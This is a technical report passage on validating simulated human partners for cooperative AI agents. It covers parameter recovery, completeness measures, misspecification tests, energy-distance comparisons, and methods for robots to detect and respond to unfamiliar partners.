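Designers can first fit the cognitive model to each person's recording and see where the estimates fall. If the fitting program allows only values within the sampled range, people whose best-fitting values lie outside it will get estimates at its limits. Many estimates at a limit suggest that the range is too narrow.

Designers can plot the estimates for two traits against each other to see whether people have combinations that the simulator never draws. They can also fit the model separately to the first and second halves of a recording to see whether the person changed. If someone makes 20 mistakes in their first 100 choices and 5 in the next 100, they have probably improved, since fewer than 1% of people with a constant error rate would show such a large gap.

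Estimates also vary by chance, and parameter recovery measures how much. The designer simulates people with known traits, has each one make as many choices as the real people did, fits the model to those choices and compares the estimates with the true values. Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of check on estimated forgetting rates.

Suppose the simulator draws error rates from 0 to 20%, and a person's true rate is 15%. If they make only 20 choices, they have a 17% chance of making at least five mistakes, which would put their estimated rate above 20%. With 200 choices, the chance of an estimate above 20% falls to about 2%. A few estimates above the limit may therefore mean only that the recordings are short.

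Recovery can also show that two traits are hard to separate, because the program will mistake one for the other in simulated people whose traits the designer knows. But it can't detect real people outside the range, since everyone in the test comes from the model.

### Why an estimate inside the range proves little

A person's fitted parameter can fall inside the sampled range even when the model describes them badly. Suppose someone walks round a table 30 times and always goes left, whichever way is shorter. Left is the shorter way on 22 of those trips. The shorter way is worth 10 points and the longer way 9. Because this person takes the shorter way 73% of the time, their best-fitting $\beta$ is about 1, well inside a range from 0 to 5.

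The low $\beta$ results from a habit that the model can't represent. An agent trained with low-$\beta$ partners would treat this person's wrong turns as random, even though all of them are predictable.

A posterior predictive check can reveal the problem. The designer draws parameter values in proportion to how plausible the recording makes them, simulates the same task with those values, and compares the simulated play with the real play. Comparing only accuracy would miss the problem, because simulated partners with a $\beta$ of 1 take the shorter way on about 22 of the 30 trips, just as the person does. But they go left on only about 18 trips, while the person goes left on all 30. The chance that a simulated partner would do the same is about 1 in 36 million, and no other value of $\beta$ makes it appreciably more likely.

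The most useful measurements are ones the model wasn't fitted to match. For example, comparing the number of mistakes at the start and end of play would detect learning. But the designer has to think of a habit before checking for it.

### Comparing the model with a flexible predictor

A flexible predictor can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use one to measure how much of the predictable part of behaviour a model captures. If $E$ is the average prediction error on new data, then

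$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

The naive error comes from a crude rule such as guessing at random. The researchers take the best achievable error from a lookup table that records how people in the training data responded to each situation and predicts the same response.

They applied this to 8,906 answers from 179 students, who said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of each of 50 gambles. The crude rule, predicting each gamble's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, a model of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities, reduced the error to 67.38. The lookup table reduced it only to 65.58, so prospect theory was 95% complete. Most of the remaining error came from variation that no prediction based only on the gamble could remove.

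By the same measure, the Poisson model of reasoning depth from Camerer and colleagues was 97% complete for games in which the best reply to a random opponent clearly beat the alternatives, but only 68% complete for games in which no action was always worse than another. A designer who had recorded only the first kind of game would have concluded that almost nothing was missing from the model.

These games also show that a good prediction can reveal little about a trait. Every average depth within a range gave the same predictions, because the model's most likely action in every game was the level-1 action.

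For simulated partners, the designer can compare the cognitive model with a network trained directly on recordings of people. A lookup table could replace the network only if the same situations recurred, which they rarely do in a game like Overcooked. If the network is much more accurate, people have habits that the model can't reproduce with any parameter setting. A small gap is less conclusive because the network may also miss some patterns, which would make the cognitive model look more complete than it is.

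A model can also achieve high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends also measuring how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. A simulator that can imitate anything will also generate partners unlike any real person.

#### Matching the average isn't enough

Another limitation of Fudenberg and colleagues' measure for domain randomization is that it scores a single prediction for everyone. One of the gambles paid 20 Swiss francs with 95% probability and nothing otherwise. The students valued it at 15.16 francs on average, but their answers ran from 1 to 20. A simulated population in which everyone answered 15.16 would match the average but contain no individual differences.

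Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead compares the whole spread of simulated answers with the spread of real ones. The score is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated},\text{people})}{D(\text{uniform},\text{people})},$$

where $D$ measures the gap between two distributions and the uniform distribution makes every possible answer equally likely. In a small invented example, one best-fitting parameter value scored 0.78 as a description of the average person but only 0.34 as a description of the population. A spread of values around it did worse for the average person, at 0.66, but much better for the population, at 0.62.

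Einsiedler also found that two other theories of choice, expected utility and disappointment aversion, couldn't produce as much variation as the students showed. A designer using such a model would need to change the model itself, because adjusting the sampling distribution couldn't produce the missing variation.

### Detecting misspecification in simulation-based inference

Some cognitive models are easy to simulate but have no usable formula for the probability of a recording. Researchers can fit them with simulation-based inference, for example by training a neural network on simulated recordings to estimate the parameters behind them. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, show that the network can give badly wrong estimates for data unlike the simulated recordings it was trained on, and that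 these estimates can look legitimate. They regard posterior predictive checks as only indirect evidence in this setting, because those checks start from the estimates.

Their own test examines the recordings before any estimation:

1. Train a network to compress each simulated recording into a short list of numbers, arranged so that the lists follow a standard bell curve.
2. Compress the real recordings with the same network.
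3. Measure how far the real lists are from the simulated ones.
4. Repeat the measurement with new simulated recordings in place of the real ones, to see how large a distance arises by chance.
5. Raise an alarm if the real distance exceeds, say, 95% of those chance distances.

The researchers tried this on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for two options until the evidence reaches a threshold. They simulated people's reaction times and replaced 10% of them with fast guesses, very slow responses like those caused by mind-wandering, or a mixture of both. The table shows the distance from the third step alongside the error in the network's estimates. The researchers measured that error by comparing the estimates with those from a slower method that doesn't learn from simulations.

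| Replaced reaction times | Distance from simulated data | Error in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |

The distance was therefore a good warning of unreliable estimates. However, the slower method also assumes the drift-diffusion model, so even estimates that match its results may describe a person badly.

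Schmitt and colleagues define misspecification more broadly than this report does. They count a model as misspecified if its simulated data as a whole differ too much from the real data, even when some parameter setting would reproduce each person's behavior. An alarm can therefore mean that the range is too narrow or that the mix of traits is wrong, and the designer needs the other checks to find out which.

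The test can miss a mismatch if the summary contains too few numbers. In an experiment with two unknown averages, two numbers were enough to estimate them, and the test detected when the averages came from the wrong distribution. It detected the wrong kind of noise only when the researchers allowed four numbers. Likewise, a program needs only the number of shorter trips to estimate the table-walker's $\beta$, but a summary containing only that number would hide the walker's preference for the left. However, the longer summary in the experiment made the network's estimates less accurate when the noise was wrong.

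The network for reaction times ignored their order, so it couldn't distinguish a person who slowed down halfway through from one who alternated between fast and slow responses.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this kind of inference, treats detecting misspecification as a normal part of the work. A designer can run the test on one person or on a whole group. One unusual person among 100 may hardly affect the group's result, but testing each person separately with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms even if nobody was unusual.

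### Comparing spacecraft partners with 20 people

Simmons and colleagues compared their simulated partners with people without fitting the model to anyone. They recruited 20 people from their research department and its colleagues, all new to the game. Each person flew the whole craft alone ten times. They then gave the same starting positions to 45 delayed partners and 45 unconstrained ones, which had no delays or perceptual limits.

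They took 22 measurements from each flight, such as how long the player held each key, and averaged them for each player. They then calculated the energy distance between the groups:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two randomly chosen people, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two randomly chosen simulated partners. The first term measures how far people are from simulated partners. The other two subtract the differences within each group, so the result is zero only if the groups have the same distribution.

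Suppose half of all people hold a key for 300 milliseconds and half for 700, while every simulated partner holds it for 500. The averages are equal, but each person's hold time differs from each partner's by 200 milliseconds, and two random people differ by 200 milliseconds on average. The energy distance is $2 \times 200 - 200 - 0 = 200$. If half the partners held the key for 300 milliseconds and half for 700, the energy distance would be zero.

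The delayed partners were at a distance of 4.12 from people, and the unconstrained partners were at 7.41. When the researchers resampled the players 5,000 times, the delayed partners were closer to people in 99.9% of the samples. To estimate the distance expected by chance, the researchers also split the 20 people into random halves 2,000 times. The distance between halves was 1.19, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 3.03. The delayed partners were therefore much closer to people than the unconstrained partners were, but still clearly different from people.

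Simmons and colleagues describe the delayed partners as about 3.5 times as far from people as people are from one another. That ratio is hard to interpret because the distance between people is measured by comparing two halves of the same group. That distance is due to chance and would shrink towards zero in a larger study, so the ratio would grow even if the partners stayed the same.

#### Where the partners differed from people

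The separate measurements are more informative than the total. The table gives averages, with standard deviations between players in brackets:

| Measurement | People | Delayed partners | Unconstrained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster press, in ms | 299 (80) | 280 (98) | 47 (9) |
| Main-engine press, in ms | 562 (171) | 353 (49) | 98 (42) |
| Time before correcting a tilt, in ms | 286 (132) | 131 (47) | 146 (77) |
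| Time with no key pressed | 45% (8) | 31% (13) | 45% (6) |
| Preference for one side | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.08) |
| Score | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

The delayed partners were closer to people on 15 of the 22 measurements. Their side-thruster presses matched best, in both average and spread. But people favoured one side much more than the delayed partners did, and none of the sampled traits sets such a preference. People also corrected tilts more slowly. Their reactions may be slower than the sampled range allows, or they may deliberately ignore small tilts. The researchers can't tell which without fitting the model to each person.

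A population of simulated partners can score close to people on average yet vary too little. Here the averages are only 32 points apart, but people's scores varied about four times as much as the simulated partners' scores. Most people in the pilot seemed either to land consistently or to succeed rarely, so a pool of partners with middling scores may contain few like either group.

The simulated partners' main-engine presses were too uniform as well as too short. Raising their mean to the human 562 milliseconds while leaving the standard deviation at 49 would put about 95% of the partners' averages between 464 and 660 milliseconds. If both groups followed bell curves, more than half of people would still fall outside that interval.

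In this game, the narrow range of main-engine presses may do little harm, because the agent controls the main engine when it flies with a human. The differences in side preference and tilt correction matter more, because the human will control the side thrusters. Designers should therefore give most weight to the behaviour the agent will encounter.

The comparison couldn't show whether people changed. Averaging each player's ten flights hides any improvement between the first and the last, and a person flying alone has no agent to adapt to.

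### How many people are enough?

Even a perfect check can examine only the people in the recordings. If a fraction $q$ of the population is outside the range, the chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes none of them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how many people could be outside when the sample contains none:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

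If all 20 people in a sample fall inside the range, a designer can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the population falls outside it. With 100 people, all inside, the limit is about 3%. Lowering it to 1 person in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people, all inside. If one person in the sample of 20 falls outside, the limit rises from 14% to about 22%.

These figures hold only if the check detects everyone who is outside the range. If it misses half of them, the upper limit after finding none among 20 people is about 28%.

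These limits also hold only if the people recorded are a random sample of those who will use the agent. Volunteers from a research department may be younger or more used to computers than its eventual users. Recording more people from the same department would lower the limit for people like them but wouldn't show how many older or less experienced users are outside the range.

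## How can an agent notice an unfamiliar kind of partner during a task?

Even if designers check recordings carefully before training, an agent will sometimes meet a person unlike any of its simulated partners. An agent that identifies its partner by Bayesian updating won't notice this by itself, because it divides all its belief among the types it knows. Some type therefore always looks likely, even when none of them fits the person.

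Suppose an agent knows three equally common types of partner, who choose the action it expects 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. It then works with a person who does so only once in every five actions:

| Actions so far | Expected actions | Belief in the 60% type | Chance that this type would choose so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 92% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 99.3% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 3 | 99.94% | 0.2% |
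| 20 | 4 | 99.995% | 0.03% |

After 20 actions, the agent is almost certain that its partner is the 60% type, although such a partner would choose so few expected actions only about once in 3,000 times. The agent's belief measures relative fit, which is how well a type explains the behaviour compared with the other types, while the last column measures absolute fit, which is whether the type could plausibly have produced the behaviour. With more observations, the agent becomes surer of the wrong type even as the evidence against that type grows. The 20 actions would have been about 800 times more likely under a 20% type, which the agent never considered.

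*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that a belief concentrated on one type shows only that the agent has discarded the others. TALENTS, the method from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, has the same limitation because, although it can switch quickly between strategies, it always acts as if its partner were following one it knows.

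### Testing whether a model could be right

One way to notice an unfamiliar partner is to test the agent's preferred model of that partner without comparing it to other models. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes simple tests that compare the model's predicted action probabilities with how often the partner recently took each action. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) develops a more general test that also works when the predictions change at every step.

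Their test needs a score for how well a series of actions suits the model. If $h_\tau(b)$ is the probability that the model gave to action $b$ at step $\tau$, and $b_\tau$ is the action in the record, one of their scores is

$$z = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{h_\tau(b_\tau)}{\max_b h_\tau(b)}.$$

An action scores 1 if the model considered it the most likely one, and less otherwise. In the example above, suppose the partner has only two options at each step. Under the 60% type, the expected action scores 1 and the other scores 0.67. A partner of that type would average 0.87, but the real person averages 0.73. The test then works out whether such a gap could be due to chance:

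1. After each real action, draw an action that the modelled partner might have taken in the same situation, and add it to an artificial record.
2. Score the real record and the artificial one, and calculate the difference.
3. Draw 50 more artificial records and compare each of them with the first one in the same way.
4. Fit a curve to these chance differences. The researchers use a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided early on.
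5. Reject the model if the real difference is too far from the peak of the curve.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reject a model when the curve's height at the real difference is less than 1% of its peak height. A symmetrical bell curve falls to that height about three standard deviations from the centre, so a correct model would have about a 1 in 400 chance of failing a single test.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, giving the program the right model in half of them and a wrong one in the other half. The partners chose actions at random, with probabilities that changed at every step. With suitable scores, the program made the right decision on nearly every step, even when partners had 20 possible actions. But 99% accuracy still allows 100 wrong steps per interaction. In Overcooked, 100 steps take 15 seconds, but a chat assistant may exchange only a handful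 of messages with someone.

The choice of score matters too. A score that compared only the overall frequencies of the actions rarely exposed a wrong model on its own, because over a long interaction every action became about equally common under both the real behaviour and the wrong model.

#### The test can't detect what the partner never shows

In a second experiment, the partners adapted to the other player in 78 simple games. The program usually accepted correct models but had mixed success rejecting wrong ones. Because it only watches, it can't detect an error in a part of the model that the interaction never tests. For example, if a model is wrong only about what a cook does when someone blocks the counter, and the agent never blocks it, the program will keep accepting the model.

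Accuracy improved considerably when the player working with these partners acted at random, which exposed more of their behaviour. An agent can't behave randomly with a real person, but it could vary choices that make little difference to the task, such as which of two equally good pots it uses. Accuracy stayed fairly low for partners controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can choose actions with almost the same probabilities. When they do, using the wrong model does little harm.

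### Trusting the forecast less

The hypothesis test leads to a yes-or-no decision. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a robot instead keeps its model of a person but relies on it less when its predictions are poor. The paper uses the Boltzmann rule and treats $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in the model rather than as the person's rationality. The estimate of $\beta$ falls if the person often makes choices that are poor according to the model.

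The robot keeps a weight on each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose a walker can go straight towards a door or veer to either side, and going straight scores 1 point more in the model. The robot begins with equal weights on $\beta$ values of 5 and 0.1, so it gives going straight a 67% chance and each side 16%. If the walker veers left once, the chance of going straight next falls to 37% and the chance of each side rises to 32%, so the robot has to keep clear of a wider area. If the walker then goes straight, it takes four steps for the higher $\beta$ to become the more likely one.

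Fisac and colleagues also let the weights drift slowly back towards equality, so that old behaviour counts for less. The robot uses the resulting forecast to choose a path with an estimated collision risk of no more than 1%. It treats the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk for the whole path. This is an underestimate, but the robot replans continually as the forecast changes.

#### Results with recorded walkers

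The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two whose confidence in their model was fixed, one high ($\beta = 10$) and one low ($\beta = 0.05$).

When people walked straight to a goal that was in the model, all three robots did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive robot nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal that wasn't in the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

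The distrustful robot also came too close to people avoiding the spill, possibly because a low $\beta$ describes someone who chooses each step almost at random, and random steps largely cancel out. After 16 steps in random directions, a walker is typically about 4 step lengths from the start, while a person heading straight for an unknown door is 16 away. A low $\beta$ therefore makes the forecast wider, but it may still not reach far enough to include that person. Frequent replanning helps because each new forecast starts from the person's current position.

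The recorded walkers also couldn't react to the quadcopter, so the experiment tested avoidance rather than cooperation.

In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a $\beta$ of 1 keeps the original forecast, and a lower value widens it. The designer chooses the lower value based on how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when its confidence is low.

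### When the person's aim is missing

A person can look irrational because they want something that the robot has never considered. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, adapted the falling $\beta$ to detect this. Their robot estimates the person's aim $g$ and $\beta$ together, and can raise a flag if the most likely $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$ for every aim it knows:

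$$\arg\max_\beta\; P(\beta \mid g, \text{behaviour}) < \epsilon \quad\text{for every } g.$$

If just one aim explains the behaviour with a high $\beta$, the robot doesn't raise the flag.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three possible aims (moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop) and mixtures of them. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right aim with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't in the model, the robot's confidence was low for every aim it considered.

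Two other cases were harder. In the first, which used a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop, so it missed the unfamiliar aim. In the second, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, an aim the robot's model included. The best path under the robot's formula lowered the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy. The robot identified the right aim when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

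#### Learning less from unexplained corrections

Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push a moving robot to correct it. The full calculation was too slow for this, so they estimated $\beta$ from how efficient the push was. If $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features that the robot knows about, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort, then

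$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, which is efficient. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it a little by accident. A robot that models only the cup's height would detect a strong push with a small effect, so it would estimate a low $\beta$ and change its behaviour less in response.

Another 12 people tested this robot and one that always learned fully from corrections. When the robots' models included the feature that people were correcting, the two didn't differ significantly. When the models lacked it, the robot that estimated $\beta$ stayed significantly closer to the behaviour people were trying to teach. Participants noticed less unwanted learning from this robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted. Ignoring a correction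 keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the person still doesn't get what they asked for.

### Noticing a sudden change

An agent may also misjudge its partner because the partner's behaviour changes. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated two robot arms sharing a table. One arm moved objects while the other helped, competed, blocked it or did very little. The second arm switched once between these behaviours.

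Without a way to detect the switch, the arms' grippers came within 10 cm of each other 2.34 times per episode after the switch. With detection, this fell to 1.11 on average. The detectors caught between 30% and 86% of switches within three steps, or 0.15 seconds. All of them reportedly caught every switch within five steps, but that conflicts with the delays given for one detector, which took at least six steps for a quarter of its switches. The differences in speed had little effect on close encounters, which ranged from 0.99 to 1.29 per episode.

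The detectors had trained on labelled examples of all 12 possible switches, so the results don't show that they could recognize a fifth kind of behaviour. One of their signals, the error in predicting the other arm's next movement, might still help. In Naik and colleagues' own method, this error rose 2.3-fold at a switch, and an agent can measure it without a label for its partner's behaviour.

### Adapting to people beyond the training range

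Some agents can cope with an unfamiliar partner without recognizing them as unfamiliar. For example, He and colleagues designed PALM, their itch-scratching method, to do this and tested it on simulated people from outside the training range.

In the simplest task, a robot had to move a person to a hidden target. The person pushed back at a right angle to the target's direction, so the push revealed where the target was. The robot trained with 36 people whose targets lay in three-quarters of a circle, and the researchers tested it with 12 whose targets lay in the remaining quarter. The itch-scratching task also tested the robot on an area it hadn't trained on. This task had three versions: itches along a line, itches anywhere in each area, and itches anywhere combined with three levels of patient activity.

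PALM uses a recurrent network to compress the last four time steps into four numbers, $z$. A second network, $D$, has to predict the person's next movement from them. The two networks train to minimize

$$\|D(z)-b_{\text{next}}\|^2 + c\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $b_{\text{next}}$ is the person's actual next movement. The KL term measures how far the distribution of $z$ is from a standard bell curve, and $c$ sets its weight. It encourages the network to give similar people similar numbers. The robot's policy receives $z$ along with its current observation, and trains at the same time.

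With a new person, the robot can collect 2,500 time steps (150 seconds) of interaction and then adjust the networks slightly to predict that person better. This adjustment doesn't require knowing the reward, which matters in caregiving because only the patient knows whether the robot is scratching the right place.

The table gives average rewards as a fraction of what a reference robot with full information earned. The last column shows a recurrent agent that doesn't learn to predict the person's movements:

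| Task | PALM, familiar people | PALM, unfamiliar people | PALM, unfamiliar, after adjustment | Recurrent agent, unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, varied activity | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

PALM did better than the recurrent agent with unfamiliar people in every task, but in the reaching task it scored only about half as much with them as with familiar people. The adjustment helped a little each time, but each result is an average over only three training runs, and most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Learning to predict movements wasn't always the reason for PALM's advantage. Without that part of the training, PALM scored 0.30 with unfamiliar people in the reaching task but 0.50 for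 itches along a line, where the full method without the adjustment scored slightly lower.

#### Compared with encoding the simulator's parameters

RMA, a method developed for walking robots, first trains a policy that receives a summary of the simulator's true parameters, such as friction. It then trains a network to infer that summary from recent events. For the itch task, the parameters He and colleagues gave the policy were the itch's position, which arm it was on and, where this varied, the patient's activity level.

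With familiar people in the reaching task, RMA and PALM both learned to help. With unfamiliar people, PALM did significantly better, and it was also ahead in the itch tasks. Plots of each method's summaries of people in the reaching task show a likely reason. PALM's summaries of the training people formed most of a ring that matched the directions of their targets, and its summaries of the unfamiliar people fell in the gap. RMA's summaries didn't form a ring, so there was no natural place for someone new.

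PALM also did better in a simulated task where the robot washes a patient's forearm, though by a smaller margin. He et al. think that if the patient helps by turning the arm, the robot may only need to keep contact with it.

All these people were simulated, and the unfamiliar ones differed from the training ones only in where their target, itch or patch of skin was. They represent trait values beyond the range, not behaviour that no setting can reproduce. He and colleagues expect PALM to fail with a deliberately obstructive person, because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on. The robot could perhaps use PALM's prediction error to detect when it needs a fallback, but they didn't test this.

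### Caution, refitting or asking

Acting cautiously is the quickest response, because the agent doesn't have to know what is wrong. A robot can slow down or keep its distance, and a kitchen agent can choose jobs that depend less on the other cook. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest falling back on a worst-case strategy if the test keeps rejecting the model. In a cooperative task, the worst cases considered should not include partners who sabotage the work.

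Refitting is useful when a partner has a familiar trait with an unfamiliar value. In the first example, the agent could add a type that chooses the expected action 20% of the time. But 4 expected actions out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the agent should keep a range of new types rather than one. Fisac and colleagues suggest refitting when confidence falls, and warn that a robot can overfit if it has little data. Refitting also won't help if the model lacks the relevant trait or aim, which can happen even when the fit is excellent, as it was for the robot that mistook people protecting their clothes for people avoiding a laptop.

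Asking the partner can directly reveal an aim that the agent's model lacks, but it interrupts the task. Bobu and colleagues recommend asking during joint tasks, but their user study tested only a robot that learned less from corrections it couldn't explain. A robot probably shouldn't keep ignoring a person's repeated corrections, even if it can't explain any of them.

#### False alarms and short encounters

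If unfamiliar partners are rare, many alarms will be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 partners are unfamiliar, and a test detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of familiar partners. It will flag 40 unfamiliar partners and about 48 familiar ones. Testing after every action adds false alarms, because each test is another chance to flag a familiar partner. The agent's first response should therefore be minor and easy to reverse. For example, it could slow down after one alarm and ask a question only if the alarm persists.

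A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to reach, and the agent may not have time in a short task. In the table at the start of this section, the agent is 92% sure of the wrong type after five actions, but that type would produce so few expected actions 8.7% of the time, which is too often to reject it. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If the person chose the expected action 50% of the time, the agent would need about 240 actions for an 80% chance of rejecting the 60% type in a single test at the 1% level. For very short tasks, it may be better to start cautiously with everyone and become less cautious as the partner's actions match the forecast.

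#### Unfamiliar but harmless

A correct alarm may also be irrelevant to the agent's task. The person who always walks round the left of the table doesn't fit the Boltzmann rule, but this doesn't matter to an agent that never goes near the table. In the example with 1,000 partners, suppose caution loses 5 points with a familiar partner and gains 50 with an unfamiliar one. Responding to every alarm then gains 2,000 points and loses about 240. If most unfamiliar partners are harmless and caution gains only 5 points with them on average, responding to every alarm gains 200 points and still loses about 240.

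Designers can reduce this problem by testing only the predictions that the agent's decisions depend on, such as whether the onions will arrive in time, rather than testing every movement. Fisac and colleagues' robot does something similar without a separate test. If a person behaves strangely on the far side of the room, the robot's forecast of their movement widens, but the robot changes course only if the wider forecast reaches its path.
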